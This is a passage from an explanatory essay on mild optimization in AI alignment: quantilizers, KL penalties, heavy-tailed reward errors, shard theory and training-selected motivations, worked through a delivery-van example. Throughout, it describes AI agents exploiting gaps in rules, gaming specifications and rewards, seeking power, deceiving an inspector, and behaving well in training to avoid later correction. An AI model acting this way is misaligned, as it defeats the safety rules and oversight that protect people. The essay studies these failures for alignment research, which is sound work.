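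The ban removes the school street from the delivery agent's options, so the base probabilities of the other routes are rescaled to add up to 1. This gives the staff lane a base probability of 1.05%. The last column of this table gives the designers' own value, which is the score minus the harm.

| q | Staff lane | Expected score | Expected harm | Designers' value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 1.05% | 6.35 | 0.084 | 6.27 |
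| 0.5 | 2.1% | 7.05 | 0.17 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 10.5% | 7.26 | 0.84 | 6.42 |
| 0.05 | 21.1% | 7.53 | 1.68 | 5.84 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 9.50 | 8.00 | 1.50 |

At q = 0.1, the expected harm is ten times the base value, the most the theorem allows, because all the harm comes from the highest-scoring route. At q = 0.01, the lane's base probability is larger than q, so the lane fills the entire top fraction and the quantilizer acts as a maximizer. The expected harm is then 95 times the base value, just below the limit of 100.

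The designers would do best with a q of about one half, but they can't see the last column. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, warns that a quantilizer has a setting that seems to improve performance as the designer changes it, while the risk grows until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the score rises at every step down, including the last one.

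### What a patch does to a quantilizer

Before the ban, the 0.1-quantilizer would have taken the school street on half its trips and the staff lane on another tenth, for an expected harm of 4.8. The ban cuts that to 0.84 but leaves the maximizer's harm at 8.

When a rule blocks a maximizer's top option, all of its probability moves to the next-best one. If a rule blocks part of a quantilizer's top fraction, other options replace that part, but each is limited by how often people choose it, and people who avoid the school street mostly use the main road. A patch therefore works on a quantilizer as long as the gaps it leaves are rare in the base distribution. This protection is gone at q = 0.01, where the quantilizer always takes the school street before the ban and the staff lane afterwards.

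The guarantee also covers the playground, which attracted the agent that cared half as much about harm as its designers did. If human drivers never cross the playground, the 0.1-quantilizer never does either, because it can make an action at most ten times as likely as it is in the base distribution. If human drivers cross it on one trip in 100,000, the quantilizer crosses it on at most one trip in 10,000. In Arbital's story, the trouble returns whenever the AI discovers new options, but a quantilizer can choose a new option only if the base distribution already produces it.

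### What the bound leaves out

The bound is a multiple of the base distribution's expected harm, so it gives little protection if that distribution is dangerous. If one driver in ten used the staff lane, the 0.1-quantilizer would use it every time. A safe distribution can also become dangerous overnight. If roadworks again close the main road and the ring road, rescaling the old probabilities gives the staff lane a share of 9%, and the 0.1-quantilizer takes it on 91% of trips. Rescaling may be the wrong method here, since nearly all real drivers might call the dispatcher if they found both roads closed. A designer would have to find out what people do in that situation, and *Embedded Agency* raises the more general problem of where trusted distributions are supposed to come from.

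An agent might avoid the gaps by choosing at random among high-scoring states instead of seeking the highest score. Tom Everitt and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), analyze such an agent when the observed reward is inflated in some states. It visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches a cutoff, and stays there. If a robot's shower is the only place with inflated rewards and many states with accurate rewards also score highly, the robot will probably settle in a good one. This requires the high-scoring states with accurate rewards to outnumber those with inflated rewards, and in a complex domain the designers can't count either kind.

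The bound also becomes weaker when the quantilizer has to do something humans rarely manage. Suppose human engineers would produce a working design for a difficult machine once in a million attempts. To produce one reliably, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and the theorem then allows any disaster to be up to a million times as likely as it is with the engineers. If the engineers would cause the disaster once in a trillion attempts, the quantilizer would cause it at most once in a million. That might be acceptable, but nobody could establish the once-in-a-trillion rate by watching engineers.

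Repetition weakens the guarantee further, and according to MIRI, Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Suppose the van makes one trip a day and the agent applies q = 0.1 to each trip separately. If the harms of the trips add up, the week's expected harm is still at most ten times the base value. But suppose the serious harm is the collapse of the lane's surface, which happens only if the van uses the lane on all five days. Quantilizing multiplies the probability of using the lane each day by ten, so the probability of a collapse rises by a factor of 10⁵, from one week in 7.7 billion to one in 77,000. Over n steps the factor can reach (1/q)ⁿ. If a system writes a thousand words and applies even a q of 0.5 to each, that factor is too large for the bound to guarantee anything. The designers can restore the original bound by having the agent rank whole weeks,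 or whole documents, and quantilize once, but the agent then has to evaluate complete plans and gets much less selection per step.

Alex Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), prove that the tendency to seek power, usually associated with maximizers, extends to much milder agents. For example, an agent might have three reachable outcomes, one of which is being switched off. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six orders. A maximizer stays on in four of them. A satisficer that accepts any outcome worth at least 3, and chooses among those with equal probability, is certain to stay on in two orders and has an even chance in the other four, so it never favors being switched off. In general, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many orders favor the larger set as favor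 the smaller one. The theorem covers satisficers, and quantilizers with a uniform base distribution.

The result depends heavily on the uniform distribution. Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer stays on two-thirds of the time, as would an agent that ignored its utilities and picked at random. By contrast, a quantilizer based on people who hand over the van whenever the dispatcher asks will refuse at most 1/q times as often as they do. So the result is a good argument against treating all options as equally likely, but a weaker one against mild optimization based on human behaviour.

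A quantilizer might also delegate its work to an agent that optimizes harder. MIRI argues that it has less reason to do this than a satisficer, because building a maximizer is a good way to satisfice but not necessarily to quantilize. If the base distribution makes delegation to a maximizer very unlikely, the quantilizer will rarely do it. According to *Embedded Agency*, though, a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own method when it improves itself or builds new agents. These claims are compatible, and which one matters depends on the task. AI engineers, unlike delivery drivers, build optimizers all the time, so building one would be an ordinary action for a quantilizer that imitates them.

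### When copying or maximizing is the better choice

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, compares the quantilizer with its two extremes. He splits the designers' true reward into an explicit part, which the agent receives, and an implicit part, which they left out. He assumes that human demonstrations are adequate, meaning that they lose at most k on the implicit part on average, and works out which strategy has the best guaranteed performance.

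If the implicit part can only reduce value, the quantilizer has the best guarantee, which is its expected score minus k/q. In the delivery example k is 0.084, so at q = 0.5 the designers are guaranteed at least 7.05 − 0.17 = 6.88. The quantilizer keeps this advantage as long as hidden benefits have some upper limit.

If hidden harm has a limit but hidden benefit does not, the best guarantee always comes from one of the two extremes, maximizing fully or copying the drivers. For example, if the designers knew that no route could do more than 1 point of hidden harm, they could let the agent maximize, and the staff lane would be worth at least 8.5 to them. If the possible harm is large, copying the drivers has the better guarantee.

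If hidden costs and benefits can both be arbitrarily large, only copying has any guarantee. Suppose each trip on the main road has a hidden cost of 20, and each trip on the ring road has a hidden benefit of about 29, so that the two cancel out across all the drivers' trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 takes the main road 98% of the time, so it keeps the cost but loses nearly all of the benefit, and the designers lose almost 20 per trip. This is consistent with Taylor's bound, which limits the cost but doesn't preserve the benefit that offset it.

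Carey's analysis also explains why the quantilizer has to draw at random. A rule that always picks the same option can raise that option's probability far above its base probability, which multiplies any expected harm from it by the same factor. For example, suppose an agent adds a bonus for normality to each option's score and takes the option with the highest total. If the bonus is half the logarithm of the base probability, the staff lane gets 7.2 and the main road 6.7, so the agent uses the lane on every trip.

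Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In one, a car between two hills had to reach a finishing line but was rewarded for displacement to the right. In another, a hopping robot had to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which players can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the imaginary designer wants to avoid. In all three, reinforcement learning on the flawed reward scored high on that reward but had poor true performance, and the quantilizers did better.

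The quantilizers, however, did less well against plain imitation than the paper's abstract suggests. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator, but those with a larger q hardly improved on it. In the car and pinball tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee. Carey points out that his quantilizers were networks trained on samples of human play, so they only approximated the distribution the theorem describes. Lack of data may explain much of the difference between tasks, since there were 3,835 recorded runs for the hopper but only 380 for pinball, and the best 1% of 380 games is fewer than four.

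### Best-of-n sampling and KL penalties

Two common techniques for language models are also forms of mild optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and a scoring program picks the best one. An answer can be picked only if the model produces it in one of the n tries, which has a probability of at most n times the answer's base probability. So 1/n corresponds to q, and Taylor's bound on cost follows in the same way. Best-of-10 sampling from the permitted routes picks the staff lane 10% of the time. Best-of-100 picks it 65% of the time, which is milder than the 0.01-quantilizer but still bad.

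The other technique is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a training cost that grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a policy P and a reference model R, it is the sum over all options of P × log(P/R), and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Tomasz Korbak, Ethan Perez and Christopher Buckley derive the best policy under such a penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). It gives each option a probability proportional to

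base probability × exp(β × score)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. At β = 1 this policy takes the staff lane on 16% of trips, and at β = 2 on 73%. Even at β = 1, the designers value its average trip at 5.9, less than the 6.3 they would get from imitation. The ban still cuts the expected harm at β = 1 from 5.1 to 1.3. These figures describe the ideal solution. How much a KL penalty slows the discovery of loopholes in real training would have to be measured.

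Unlike a quantilizer, a KL-penalized policy responds to the size of the scores as well as their order. If the staff lane scored 14 instead of 9.5, the 0.1-quantilizer would still take it on 10.5% of trips, but the KL-penalized policy at β = 1 would take it on 95%. The KL penalty sets no fixed cap on how much a high score can raise an option's probability. Larger errors in the score can therefore do more damage, so it matters how often very large errors occur.

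### Rare and enormous errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the score comes from a reward model, a network that developers train to predict human ratings. This score is the true utility plus an error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies how the result of optimizing this score depends on the error's tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if, as t grows, the chance of a value above t falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

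They prove that if scores under the base policy are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise the frequency of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in 200 and otherwise leave the base policy unchanged. This adds at least 5 to the average score, with a KL divergence of about 0.07 nats. If the policy instead makes scores above a million occur five times in a million answers, the average still rises by about 5 or more, but the divergence is only 0.00014 nats. With an exponential tail, adding 5 to the average in this way would require a divergence of about 5 nats, however high the score threshold.

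When the high scores come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, such a policy is no more useful than the base model. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if error and true utility are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises the utility of the best policy without limit.

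Extreme errors can also make strong selection useless for an agent that picks at random among options that score above a threshold, much as a satisficer or a quantilizer with a small q does. But Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of utility, average utility falls only to that of the base distribution. In the delivery example the error isn't independent, because the shortcut is fast for the same reason that it is dangerous, and an agent with a high threshold does much worse than the drivers.

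The available measurements suggest that large errors are rare in existing reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models. One model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were approximately normally distributed, and so light-tailed. They also ran an automated search for strings with extreme scores. A policy that used the best string from this search in 1% of its answers would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Kwa and colleagues concede that they searched only a tiny part of the space, and that later sources of reward may be heavy-tailed, as financial returns are.

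Light tails don't fully explain why the method works, though. Earlier experiments at OpenAI found that true performance eventually falls when a policy optimizes a small reward model too far, which shouldn't happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility. Kwa and colleagues think the errors do depend on utility, so the answers a reward model overrates most are often ones people dislike. They also note that a policy with almost no KL divergence and an enormous score is only one of many good solutions to the training problem, and training may well find a different one.

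A designer can rule out the low-penalty manoeuvre by capping the reward, but a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. Another remedy is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) studies Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL as the case of order 1. Higher orders put more weight on the options whose probability has risen by the largest factor. In the example with scores above 1,000, the divergence of order 2 is about 10 nats, compared with 0.07 for KL, and it grows as the policy moves further out. At infinite order only the largest factor counts, so limiting the divergence caps the factor by which any option's probability can rise, as in a quantilizer. The paper's experiments use orders from 1 to 10 to train language models on rewards deliberately made heavy-tailed,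 because widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

### Imitators that can't rule anything out

The playground was safe from the quantilizer because the base distribution gave it zero probability. In practice, the base distribution is a model trained on a finite record of human behaviour, and a sensible model doesn't give an action zero probability merely because it is missing from that record. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an optimizer can exploit these nonzero probabilities.

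An agent can stay close to a model of a person without staying close to the person. Suppose a careful driver would never cross a playground, but a model of the driver assigns that a probability of one in a thousand. An agent that matches the model will cross the playground about once in a thousand trips. Its KL divergence from the model is zero, but its divergence from the driver is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Suppose the demonstrators are drivers and it snows for the first time. One hypothesis is that they will drive as before. Another is that they drive normally until the first snow and then do whatever maximizes the score. Both fit the record equally well, since it contains no snow, and the second needs only a slightly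 longer program. If that program is longer by Δ bits, the imitator gives the second hypothesis at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first. An agent under a KL penalty can then wait for snow and switch to near-optimal scoring, with a one-time increase in KL divergence of about Δ bits. That increase depends on how simple the score and the new event are to describe, but not on how much data the imitator has seen. More data only leaves fewer simple events that haven't yet occurred, and the paper proves that their number shrinks extraordinarily slowly.

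A quantilizer based on the same imitator would be harder to exploit. If Δ is 20, the second hypothesis gets a weight of about one in a million, and a 0.1-quantilizer can raise the chance of acting on it to about one in 100,000. A KL budget of 20 bits would let an agent act on it every time.

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral. One copy played a student. They fine-tuned another to play a teacher, rewarding it when a sentiment classifier judged the student's replies to be positive. The teacher had a total KL budget for each conversation. With 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier scored each silence as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less consistently but still used most of its budget to reach silence. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour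 certain if the base model produces it once in 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores a student like this in even one of 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

The teacher used most of its budget in its first few replies, because silence is easy to predict once it has begun. When the experimenters lengthened the conversations without raising the total budget, the teacher was silent no less often, and with 20 nats it was silent more often. A large change in behaviour can therefore add up to only a small penalty per word, and Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total penalty.

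The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can amplify a simple behaviour that has a low but nonzero probability under the imitator. It doesn't show that high-scoring behaviours are simple in general. The silent teacher didn't wait for any new event, and silence is a harmless gap that the agent found through the search done by training.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator as the base policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the leftover probability. If the true hypothesis is in the set, anything the demonstrator would never do gets a probability of zero, and any KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as the same limit relative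 to the demonstrator. In the first snow, the van would mostly call the dispatcher. The probability of asking falls toward zero over time. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a model of realistic size. An ensemble of ordinary models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

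## Would a policy made of learned habits and values look for gaps?

Every agent considered so far scores each route. When a rule removes some routes, the agent chooses the one with the highest score among the rest. A trained network's behaviour may instead come from many habits, each tied to the kind of situation in which training strengthened it, with no overall ranking of routes. If so, a rule that blocks a route removes one response to one situation, and the network won't necessarily compare the remaining routes.

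Shard theory is the best-known version of this picture. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Shard Theory*, a series of online essays, and it began as a theory of people. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of someone whose reward centre becomes active when they see a friend smile. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to see the friend or tell a joke. After many such events the person has a shard, the theory's name for the kind of context-dependent influence that Turner calls a value.

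### How reward builds habits

Turner applies the idea to AI in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). The essay deals with policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly, without first building a model of its environment. In the simplest of them, each action changes the network's parameters by

learning rate × reward × gradient of log(probability of the action)

The gradient is the direction of change in the network's weights that makes an action more likely in a given situation. Reward sets the size of the step, and a negative reward reverses its direction. The formula doesn't require the network to represent reward, let alone have it as a goal.

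Turner originally wrote that reward reinforces the computations that produced the action. He later withdrew that as a general claim about policy gradients, and now says that reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. This weaker claim is enough for the objection.

Suppose developers train the delivery agent with the school street closed, starting from the human drivers' habits, and one parameter per route controls how often the van takes it. The average change to a route's parameter is proportional to the route's probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average score of 6.35. This product is about 0.34 for the main road and 0.033 for the staff lane. The main road's parameter therefore grows about ten times as fast, and the lane's share of trips falls at first even though the lane has the highest score. Training will eventually favour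 the lane if the van keeps trying it occasionally, but if training ends early, the policy will have a strong habit of taking the main road and almost no tendency to use the gap.

Turner doubts that training will usually produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. Many people had expected a very capable policy to end up pursuing reward itself. Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that pursue it. Selection for reward is also selection for anything that always accompanies it. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

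### When the usual route is closed

Suppose the van reaches a barrier across the school street, and its policy consists of three learned tendencies. The tendency to keep heading toward the destination adds 3 points to the staff lane and 1 to the main road. The tendency to follow signposted roads adds 3 to the main road, and the tendency to call for help when stuck adds 2 to asking the dispatcher. The van takes the main road, which has 4 points, against 3 for the staff lane and 2 for asking the dispatcher.

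If snow covers the signs, the tendency to follow signposted roads is no longer active. The tendency to take the lane, at 3, is now the strongest, so the van drives past the school. The lane is no faster than before, and the policy hasn't compared outcomes in either case. It acts on whichever tendencies the situation activates, and sometimes that takes it through a gap in the rules.

This policy differs from a gap-seeking optimizer in two ways. It would never cross the playground, however fast the route, unless something in its training had made playgrounds look like roads. But in the snow it would take the staff lane even if the main road were faster, which no score maximizer would do.

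There is also more reason to expect the next gap to be near the last one if a policy is made of habits than if it is a maximizer. A habit carries over to new situations because they resemble old ones, whereas a maximizer moves to a similar option only if similar options happen to score well. A designer who patches a policy made of habits might therefore see it make several similar mistakes in a row, like Arbital's chess program with its queen.

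Shards can be more than simple reflexes, though. In Turner's candy example, one disposition activates when the person is hungry and candy seems obtainable, and it gives the person's general planning ability the goal "get candy". If the van's tendency to head for the destination can also use a planner, a barrier may trigger the search that the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument describes. The resulting plan then depends on which other shards are active and which features of a plan they discourage. Shard theory allows for planning, but how much trained networks plan is an empirical question.

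### Wanting the grade or wanting the thing graded

Turner's case for such planners rests on a distinction between grader-optimizers and value-executing agents. A grader-optimizer makes decisions mainly to get a high output from some evaluation procedure, which could be a person, a program or a function within the agent itself. A value-executing agent also evaluates plans, but it does so to get what it cares about rather than to get a high evaluation.

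In the story of the mother and her son, the boy who cares only about her judgment is a grader-optimizer. He works hard at first. Then he notices that she has a crush on the gym teacher and slightly overrates plans that involve being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time by the gym. Much later, when he understands her judgment completely, he discovers that she would give a rating of ten million, instead of eight or nine, to a certain pattern of scribbles on a blackboard made with his head tilted at 63 degrees. A boy who cares about working hard would have no reason to use either discovery.

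Turner accepts using a grader during training, but he opposes making the grade the trained agent's motive. He thinks it unsurprising that designers who do this run into the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem.

Turner's claim that reflective agents guard against their own errors applies to agents that act on learned values. His example is an AI that values making diamonds and can predict where different ways of searching for plans would lead. Suppose it considers searching through plans that involve simulating hostile superintelligences, some of which would trick it into expecting a great many diamonds. It can predict that this search would get it tricked and produce few real diamonds. It would make more by improving its synthesis methods, so it thinks about those instead.

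Turner also sketched a planning procedure in code. The agent starts with an empty plan and samples five possible changes to it. It accepts a change if it expects the change to lead to more diamonds, and continues until it finds no further improvement. It never lists every possible plan and picks the one with the highest rating.

This argument gives the agent a reason not to fool its own values, but a safety rule usually comes from somebody else. Suppose the government bans diamond mining in one district and sends an inspector. The diamond-making AI may have a strong reason to deceive the inspector, even though it has no reason to deceive itself about how many diamonds it has. Similarly, a van that values only fast deliveries can estimate travel times accurately and still treat the ban on the school street as an obstacle to get around, like a flood. It uses the staff lane because the lane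 is open. It doesn't care what any monitor records, so it isn't a grader-optimizer.

So an agent that acts on its values has a reason to leave gaps alone only if it values what the rule is meant to protect. Turner's distinction does help in that case. If the van cares about the children, it has no interest in a hole in the filter, just as the hard-working boy has no interest in the gym teacher.

### Humans search only a little and still go wrong

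Turner says that he rarely considers more than three plans at a time, and most of the selection happens when his habits bring those plans to mind. A search that small seems unlikely to find a plan that exploits a flaw in his judgment. One commenter replied that people are the best example we have of agents made of shards, and they still join cults and adopt disastrous ideologies, so even their limited search is evidently enough to lead them to dangerous ideas. An AI that matched the abilities of a whole society might have to search as much as a society does, and would then encounter such ideas at least as often.

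Turner answered that most of these cases involve other people who deliberately make ideas persuasive. The commenter pointed out that many harmful religions and philosophies seem to come from people who were honestly trying to answer hard questions. Turner partly accepted this and raised his estimate of how common dangerous thoughts are. He said this didn't affect his original claim, which was about agents that search all possible plans or try to maximize a grader's output.

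Both can be right, because a small risk per decision adds up. Suppose one in a million of the plans that occur to an agent is disastrous but appealing. If the agent considers three plans per decision, it has a 95% chance of meeting at least one such plan in a million decisions. A person may never make that many important decisions, but a widely used AI system could make them in a day. Reflection can lower this risk, but only for plans that are dangerous by the agent's own standards.

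Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, raised the more basic objection that considering only two or three plans doesn't make an agent safe, because the plans aren't random and their safety depends on how the agent came up with them. The first three plans that occur to an experienced burglar are more dangerous than three thousand drawn at random. The designers of a quantilizer fix the base distribution in advance, but a shard-like policy learns its distribution of plans in training, so if training rewarded exploiting gaps, the policy will tend to propose plans that exploit them.

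### Can anyone define the difference?

Shah also asked Turner for a definition of a grader-optimizer that would cover the systems likely to come out of proposals based on human approval, exclude Turner's own planning procedure, and explain why those systems were likely to end in disaster when his procedure was not. Turner's procedure seemed to Shah like an ordinary planner that keeps changing its plan until the predicted number of diamonds stops rising, and he couldn't see why that didn't count as optimizing a grader's output.

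Turner tried several times to define a grader-optimizer, for example as an agent whose decisions aim to maximize the output of some evaluating part, but conceded that none of his definitions was sufficient. He could still describe how the code would differ. A grader-optimizer would choose plans by the predicted output of its diamond-evaluator, whereas his agent would choose them by the predicted number of diamonds. He later added that the two agents would also think of different plans, because training that rewarded high evaluations would produce an agent that makes plans about the evaluator, including plans to study how it works.

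Shah replied that both agents act on predictions and rely on some part of themselves to notice when a plan involves a trick. If the difference between them lies in what training reinforced, he argued, the argument should be about training. He asked why the mother's efforts wouldn't instead produce a boy who values challenging work, enrols in harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

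The objection from values seems weakest to me where it relies on Turner's distinction, which describes two possible products of training but doesn't help a developer predict which one a given training run will produce. The distinction is still meaningful in particular cases, even without a general definition of grader-optimizers. If the camera on the staff lane breaks, a van that tracks the monitor will change its route, while one that tracks the danger to children won't.

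### From many habits to one goal

Even if training first produces a collection of habits, it may later turn them into something close to an agent with a single goal, through a process that *Value Formation* describes.

The model starts with an agent that has many shallow heuristics, each recommending actions when it detects some feature of the world. Together they do much better than chance, but the environment is too complex for fixed responses. Training therefore adds a general-purpose search, which takes a description of a problem and a model of the world and returns actions that solve the problem.

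Training is greedy, meaning that it makes only changes that improve performance right away. The heuristics contain know-how that the model of the world lacks, so cutting them out and pointing this search directly at reward would make the agent worse. Instead, the heuristics come to control the search. They can determine which problems it is applied to, steer it away from certain plans, or override its answers, much as fear can make a person flinch from a thought or jump back from a snake.

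The agent then uses search to study its heuristics. It observes when each one is active, imagines how that heuristic would respond in other situations, and works out what it tends to achieve. For example, the agent can summarize a heuristic that always picks good chess moves as "win at chess". It adds these summaries to its model of the world and starts to pursue them directly, including in situations the heuristics never covered. Finally, it combines them into a single goal, because conflicting heuristics make it waste effort and undo its own work, and because checking a long list of heuristics takes too much time.

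*Value systematization* describes a similar tendency that doesn't require a separate search module. An agent comes to represent its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones, as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity.

Either process would change how a policy responds to a ban. Suppose training has given the van a habit of avoiding the school street, and the van later works out what the habit is for. If it concludes that the purpose is to keep away from children, it will also avoid the staff lane and the playground, which no rule mentions. If it concludes that the purpose is to avoid penalties, it will look for routes that carry none. The same process can therefore close gaps that nobody has noticed, or cause a policy that was harmlessly following its habits to start looking for gaps. The outcome depends on which purpose the agent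 infers, and a history with only one banned street is consistent with both.

Turner liked the model but disagreed with part of it. He didn't see why the heuristics would lose control to the search, and he was wary of describing the search as finding the best available solution, because that assumption brings back the problems of an agent that scans every plan. The reply was that the search also favors low effort, so it often settles for a familiar plan and would examine consequences closely only when the stakes were high. Turner doubted that even people work this way, since they often panic when their lives are at stake.

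The model outlines a possible path but gives no evidence that networks follow it. The last steps are also uncertain because the model assumes greedy training, which accepts only immediate improvements and so could stall halfway, with habits still controlling a capable planner. *Value Formation* describes something like this halfway state in humans.

### Rebuilding a forbidden plan from permitted parts

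Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that a habit of flinching from bad plans would not give good protection in the halfway state. He imagines developers who train an AI until it stops having deceptive thoughts. The AI is also good at solving problems in general, and deceiving its operators would still help it succeed. As it becomes more capable, its ordinary methods of reasoning lead it to deceive them through steps that training never discouraged.

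The delivery van's policy, for example, might have learned in training to drop any plan that it recognizes as driving past the school. It might also have learned a useful general method for planning routes, which is to turn a map into numbered segments with travel times, find the shortest chain, and follow it one segment at a time. If the method returns segments 14, 9 and 22, none of them looks like driving past the school, so the policy doesn't drop the plan, even though segment 9 is the staff lane, which goes past the school.

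The policy in this example has a useful general skill that can find a shortcut in the map, but it has no desire to get around its rule. More training against the particular thought would remove neither the skill nor the shortcut. This example is a more serious reply to shard theory than the comparison with cults, because the policy still finds the gap even if it consists of learned habits, as shard theory claims.

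However, this argument describes a hypothetical system, and it depends on what the policy learned to avoid. If training tied the aversion to certain words or streets, abstract reasoning won't trigger it. If training tied it to the expected result, the policy has another chance to notice the problem when it predicts what following segment 9 will involve. Turner's reflective agent, if it cares about the children, will also check the answer before acting on it, because it will know that a list of numbered segments leaves out what matters to it. An agent with only a reflexive aversion has no such reason to check.

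### Which motivations does training select?

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks Turner's claim about reward covers too few methods. A questioner in *when is reward ever the optimization target* relates Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The clearest candidates are model-based methods, in which the agent predicts the reward of possible actions and uses the predictions to choose. Such an agent compares options by design, so if its first choice is banned, it takes the next-best.

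In 2023 Turner added a note limiting his essay to policy-gradient methods without such a model. He has also become less confident that training won't produce reward optimizers. In 2022 he argued that an agent learns its values before it learns what reward is, so thoughts about reward come too late to become its main motive. But language models have read about reward, and about AIs that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. He still predicts that ordinary training alone won't turn a system into a reward optimizer.

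The word "reward" is also hard to define in the study of people and animals. De Font Reaulx describes two opposing demands that theories of natural agents place on reward, which must be both a signal simple enough to be innate and something the agent is trying to achieve.

Turner also separates reward optimization from specification gaming, in which a system earns reward through a solution its designers didn't intend, such as writing a test's expected answers into a program instead of making the program work. He regards nearly all of what people call reward hacking as specification gaming. He can use this distinction to defend his claim about reward, but it doesn't help much against the nearest-unblocked-strategy argument, because specification gaming exploits a gap, and a policy can do that without having reward as its goal.

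In December 2025, the AI safety organization Redwood Research published *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which tries to bring these positions together. The model treats an AI's behaviour as the result of many cognitive patterns that gain or lose influence during training. A pattern gains influence, or is selected, when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Very different motivations can do equally well by this standard. One is a desire for reward, or for whatever else leads to selection. Another is a long-term goal of the AI's own, which gives the AI a reason to behave well in training so that it keeps its influence afterwards. A third is a collection of context-dependent drives that together happen to produce well-rewarded behaviour, which is close to what shard theory describes.

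The table applies this reasoning to the delivery van. The predictions are inferences from the model and haven't come from an experiment.

| What drives the policy | If training rewarded trips down the staff lane | If the lane first appears after training |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for the children | Avoids the lane and loses influence to patterns that use it | Avoids the lane |
| A patchwork of habits | Develops a habit of using the lane | Uses the lane if it resembles routes that earned reward |
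| Desire for reward | Uses the lane | Uses the lane if it expects a high reward for the trip |
| A long-term goal of its own | Uses the lane in order to keep its influence | Uses the lane if that serves the goal and the risk of correction is low |

The middle column shows a problem for developers who hope that training will instil good values. As long as the grader gives 9.5 for the staff lane and 7 for the main road, a policy that cares about the children earns less reward, so training works against the motivation the developers want. This holds whichever theory of how shards form is correct. The motivation might still survive if the van hardly ever tries the lane, because training can only reward trips the van makes.

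If the lane never appears in training, all four policies take the main road and earn 7. Selection by reward then favors none of them, although they will behave differently once the lane is on the map. The outcome depends on which motivation the network was most likely to develop. A motivation may be more likely because it is simpler, because it came first, or because the network had already picked it up from human writing.

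## Do trained networks plan, and are their errors consistent?

Developers can't learn why the van takes the main road just by watching it do so in training. Researchers can learn more by looking inside a network for signs that it predicts the outcomes of its options, or by running the same system many times on the same task to see whether it makes the same mistake each time. An optimizer that seeks gaps would need to compare its options internally in some way, and it would use the same gap on every run unless other options scored equally well.

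### Reading a plan, then changing it

Each layer of a network produces many numbers, called activations, as it processes an input. A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict something from those numbers, such as the move a chess network will choose two turns later. If the probe predicts accurately, and a similar probe on an untrained copy of the network doesn't, training has put the information in the activations.

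But a network can carry information that it never uses, so researchers also alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. In activation patching, they replace some activations with those the network produced on a different input. In ablation, they set some to zero, and in steering, they shift the activations in a chosen direction.

Suppose a probe on the delivery van's network detects a signal for the staff lane three turns before the van gets there. The network may be planning to use the lane, or its activations may only reflect that the lane is nearby. If the researchers replace that signal with one for the main road and the van changes its next turn, the signal helped steer the van.

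### A maze network with more than one goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that other researchers had trained to reach cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

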